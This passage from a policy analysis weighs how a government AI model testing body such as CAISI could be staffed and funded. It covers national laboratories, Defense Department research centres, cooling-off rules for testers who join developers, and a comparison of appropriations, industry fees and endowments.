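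The Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories offer a different solution. They have supercomputers, secure buildings and experts on the dangers that CAISI most needs to understand, and because contractors run them, their staff are not on civil service pay scales. IFP expects CAISI to develop its tests for weapons with other agencies, including the Energy Department. The laboratories' contracts have their own conflict-of-interest rules, which would need to cover AI partnerships. Several laboratories already use models from OpenAI or Anthropic in their research, so a team that tests a developer's model should not also depend on that developer for its other work.

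### Federally funded research centres

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed giving part of the work to research centres that the Defense Department already funds. The proposal names MIT Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University. All have worked on AI and cybersecurity. The federation argues that the extra cost would be manageable because the centres already have contracts and technical staff.

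The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the US government's system for approving cloud services. An outside assessor examines the service, and officials decide whether agencies may use it. The main difference is that cloud companies pay their own assessors, while the government would pay the research centres. Federal rules also require these centres to be free of organisational conflicts of interest.

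The proposal covers only the tests of hacking ability under Executive Order 14409. A centre with expertise in secret software flaws may know little about deception or biology, and it would have to compete with developers for people who know how to test frontier models. Its employees are not federal officials, so many of the legal restrictions on former officials would not apply to them. If the Defense Department wanted a waiting period for departing employees, it would have to put one in the centre's contract.

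Research centres could expand the government's testing capacity sooner than a new agency could. CAISI would still need its own experts, because someone in government has to know enough to question the centres' results.

### Staff who move to and from developers

Government testing bodies already depend on former employees of developers. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, once led OpenAI's governance team, and other senior staff have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People also move from these bodies to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, later joined Anthropic. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, became head of safety at the American institute and has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

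Someone who has trained a frontier model knows where a developer is likely to have cut corners, and a developer that hires former testers may run better tests itself. But testers may go easy on a company they hope to join. They may also take knowledge of secret tests with them, as KPMG's recruits from the accounting regulator did.

Existing rules only partly restrict what officials can do after they leave government. Former American officials can never represent a company before the government on a specific matter that they worked on personally, and some senior officials have to wait a year before lobbying their old agency. But the law usually allows them to work for the company and advise it privately. British civil servants may need permission for a new job for up to two years after they leave, and the government can impose a delay or other conditions.

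A stricter rule could bar testers from joining a developer for six months after they last tested one of its models. By then, many test questions would be out of date. The rule would also make recruitment harder, because few engineers want to spend half a year unemployed, but the government could solve this by paying them during the wait. At a salary of $195,200, paying ten departing testers a year would cost about $1 million, much less than replacing a compromised set of tests.

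Licensed private auditors would need similar rules, and they would compete for the same people. If Congress created a market for IVOs, the new firms would try to hire CAISI's staff among their first recruits. The office that licensed the firms might then have trouble keeping people who could judge their work.

### Annual budgets, fees and endowments

Annual appropriations keep a testing body accountable to elected politicians and free of developers' money, but they are unstable. For fiscal year 2027, the president asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI. In May, the House appropriations committee considered a bill that would cut the budget of its parent agency, NIST, by about $160 million, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related* (2026). Congress could still protect CAISI's funding within a smaller NIST, but a researcher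 considering a job there cannot be sure that it will.

| Source of money | Stability | Independence from developers | Independence from politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Low | High | Low |
| Industry fees set by law | Medium; depends on a few companies | Medium | Medium |
| Multi-year grant or endowment | High | High, if no developer contributes | High, but not complete |

NIST managers could also move some money to CAISI without waiting for Congress, because about 70% of the agency's main research account is flexible, according to IFP. But they could move it back just as easily the next year.

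Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. If five developers split the cost of IFP's equipped CAISI equally, each would pay $16.8 million a year. The largest companies covered by the July FRONTIER bill spend at least $10 billion on AI in three years, so three years of fees would be about 0.5% of that minimum. Developers could easily afford this, but the industry might demand faster reviews in return, as drug companies did for the fees they pay the FDA.

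Gifts are riskier than compulsory fees because a donor can stop giving. IFP supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, which could accept money from industry and charities for projects such as fellowships. Unless the law excluded frontier developers, they could pay to train the people who test their models.

Gifts of computing raise a similar problem. OpenAI and Anthropic will offer a new British biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The credits are not for UK AISI, but they are worth about three times its annual budget. A testing body that relied on a gift of that size would find it hard to risk upsetting the donor.

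An endowment would give a testing body the most security. If the body could safely spend 4% of it a year, it would need $2.1 billion to produce $84 million. Congress is unlikely to provide that much at once, and would find it hard to take the money back if the body did poor work. A five-year appropriation would cost $420 million and still let the body offer researchers contracts that last longer than one year's budget.

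No funding model is completely safe from politicians. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so it does not depend on annual votes in Congress. But in 2025, its acting director declined to request more money, and Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau could receive.

A government could fund the testing body through a five-year appropriation and charge the industry a levy that goes to the Treasury instead of to the testing body. Developers would still pay for the testing, but the testers' jobs would not depend on any one developer.
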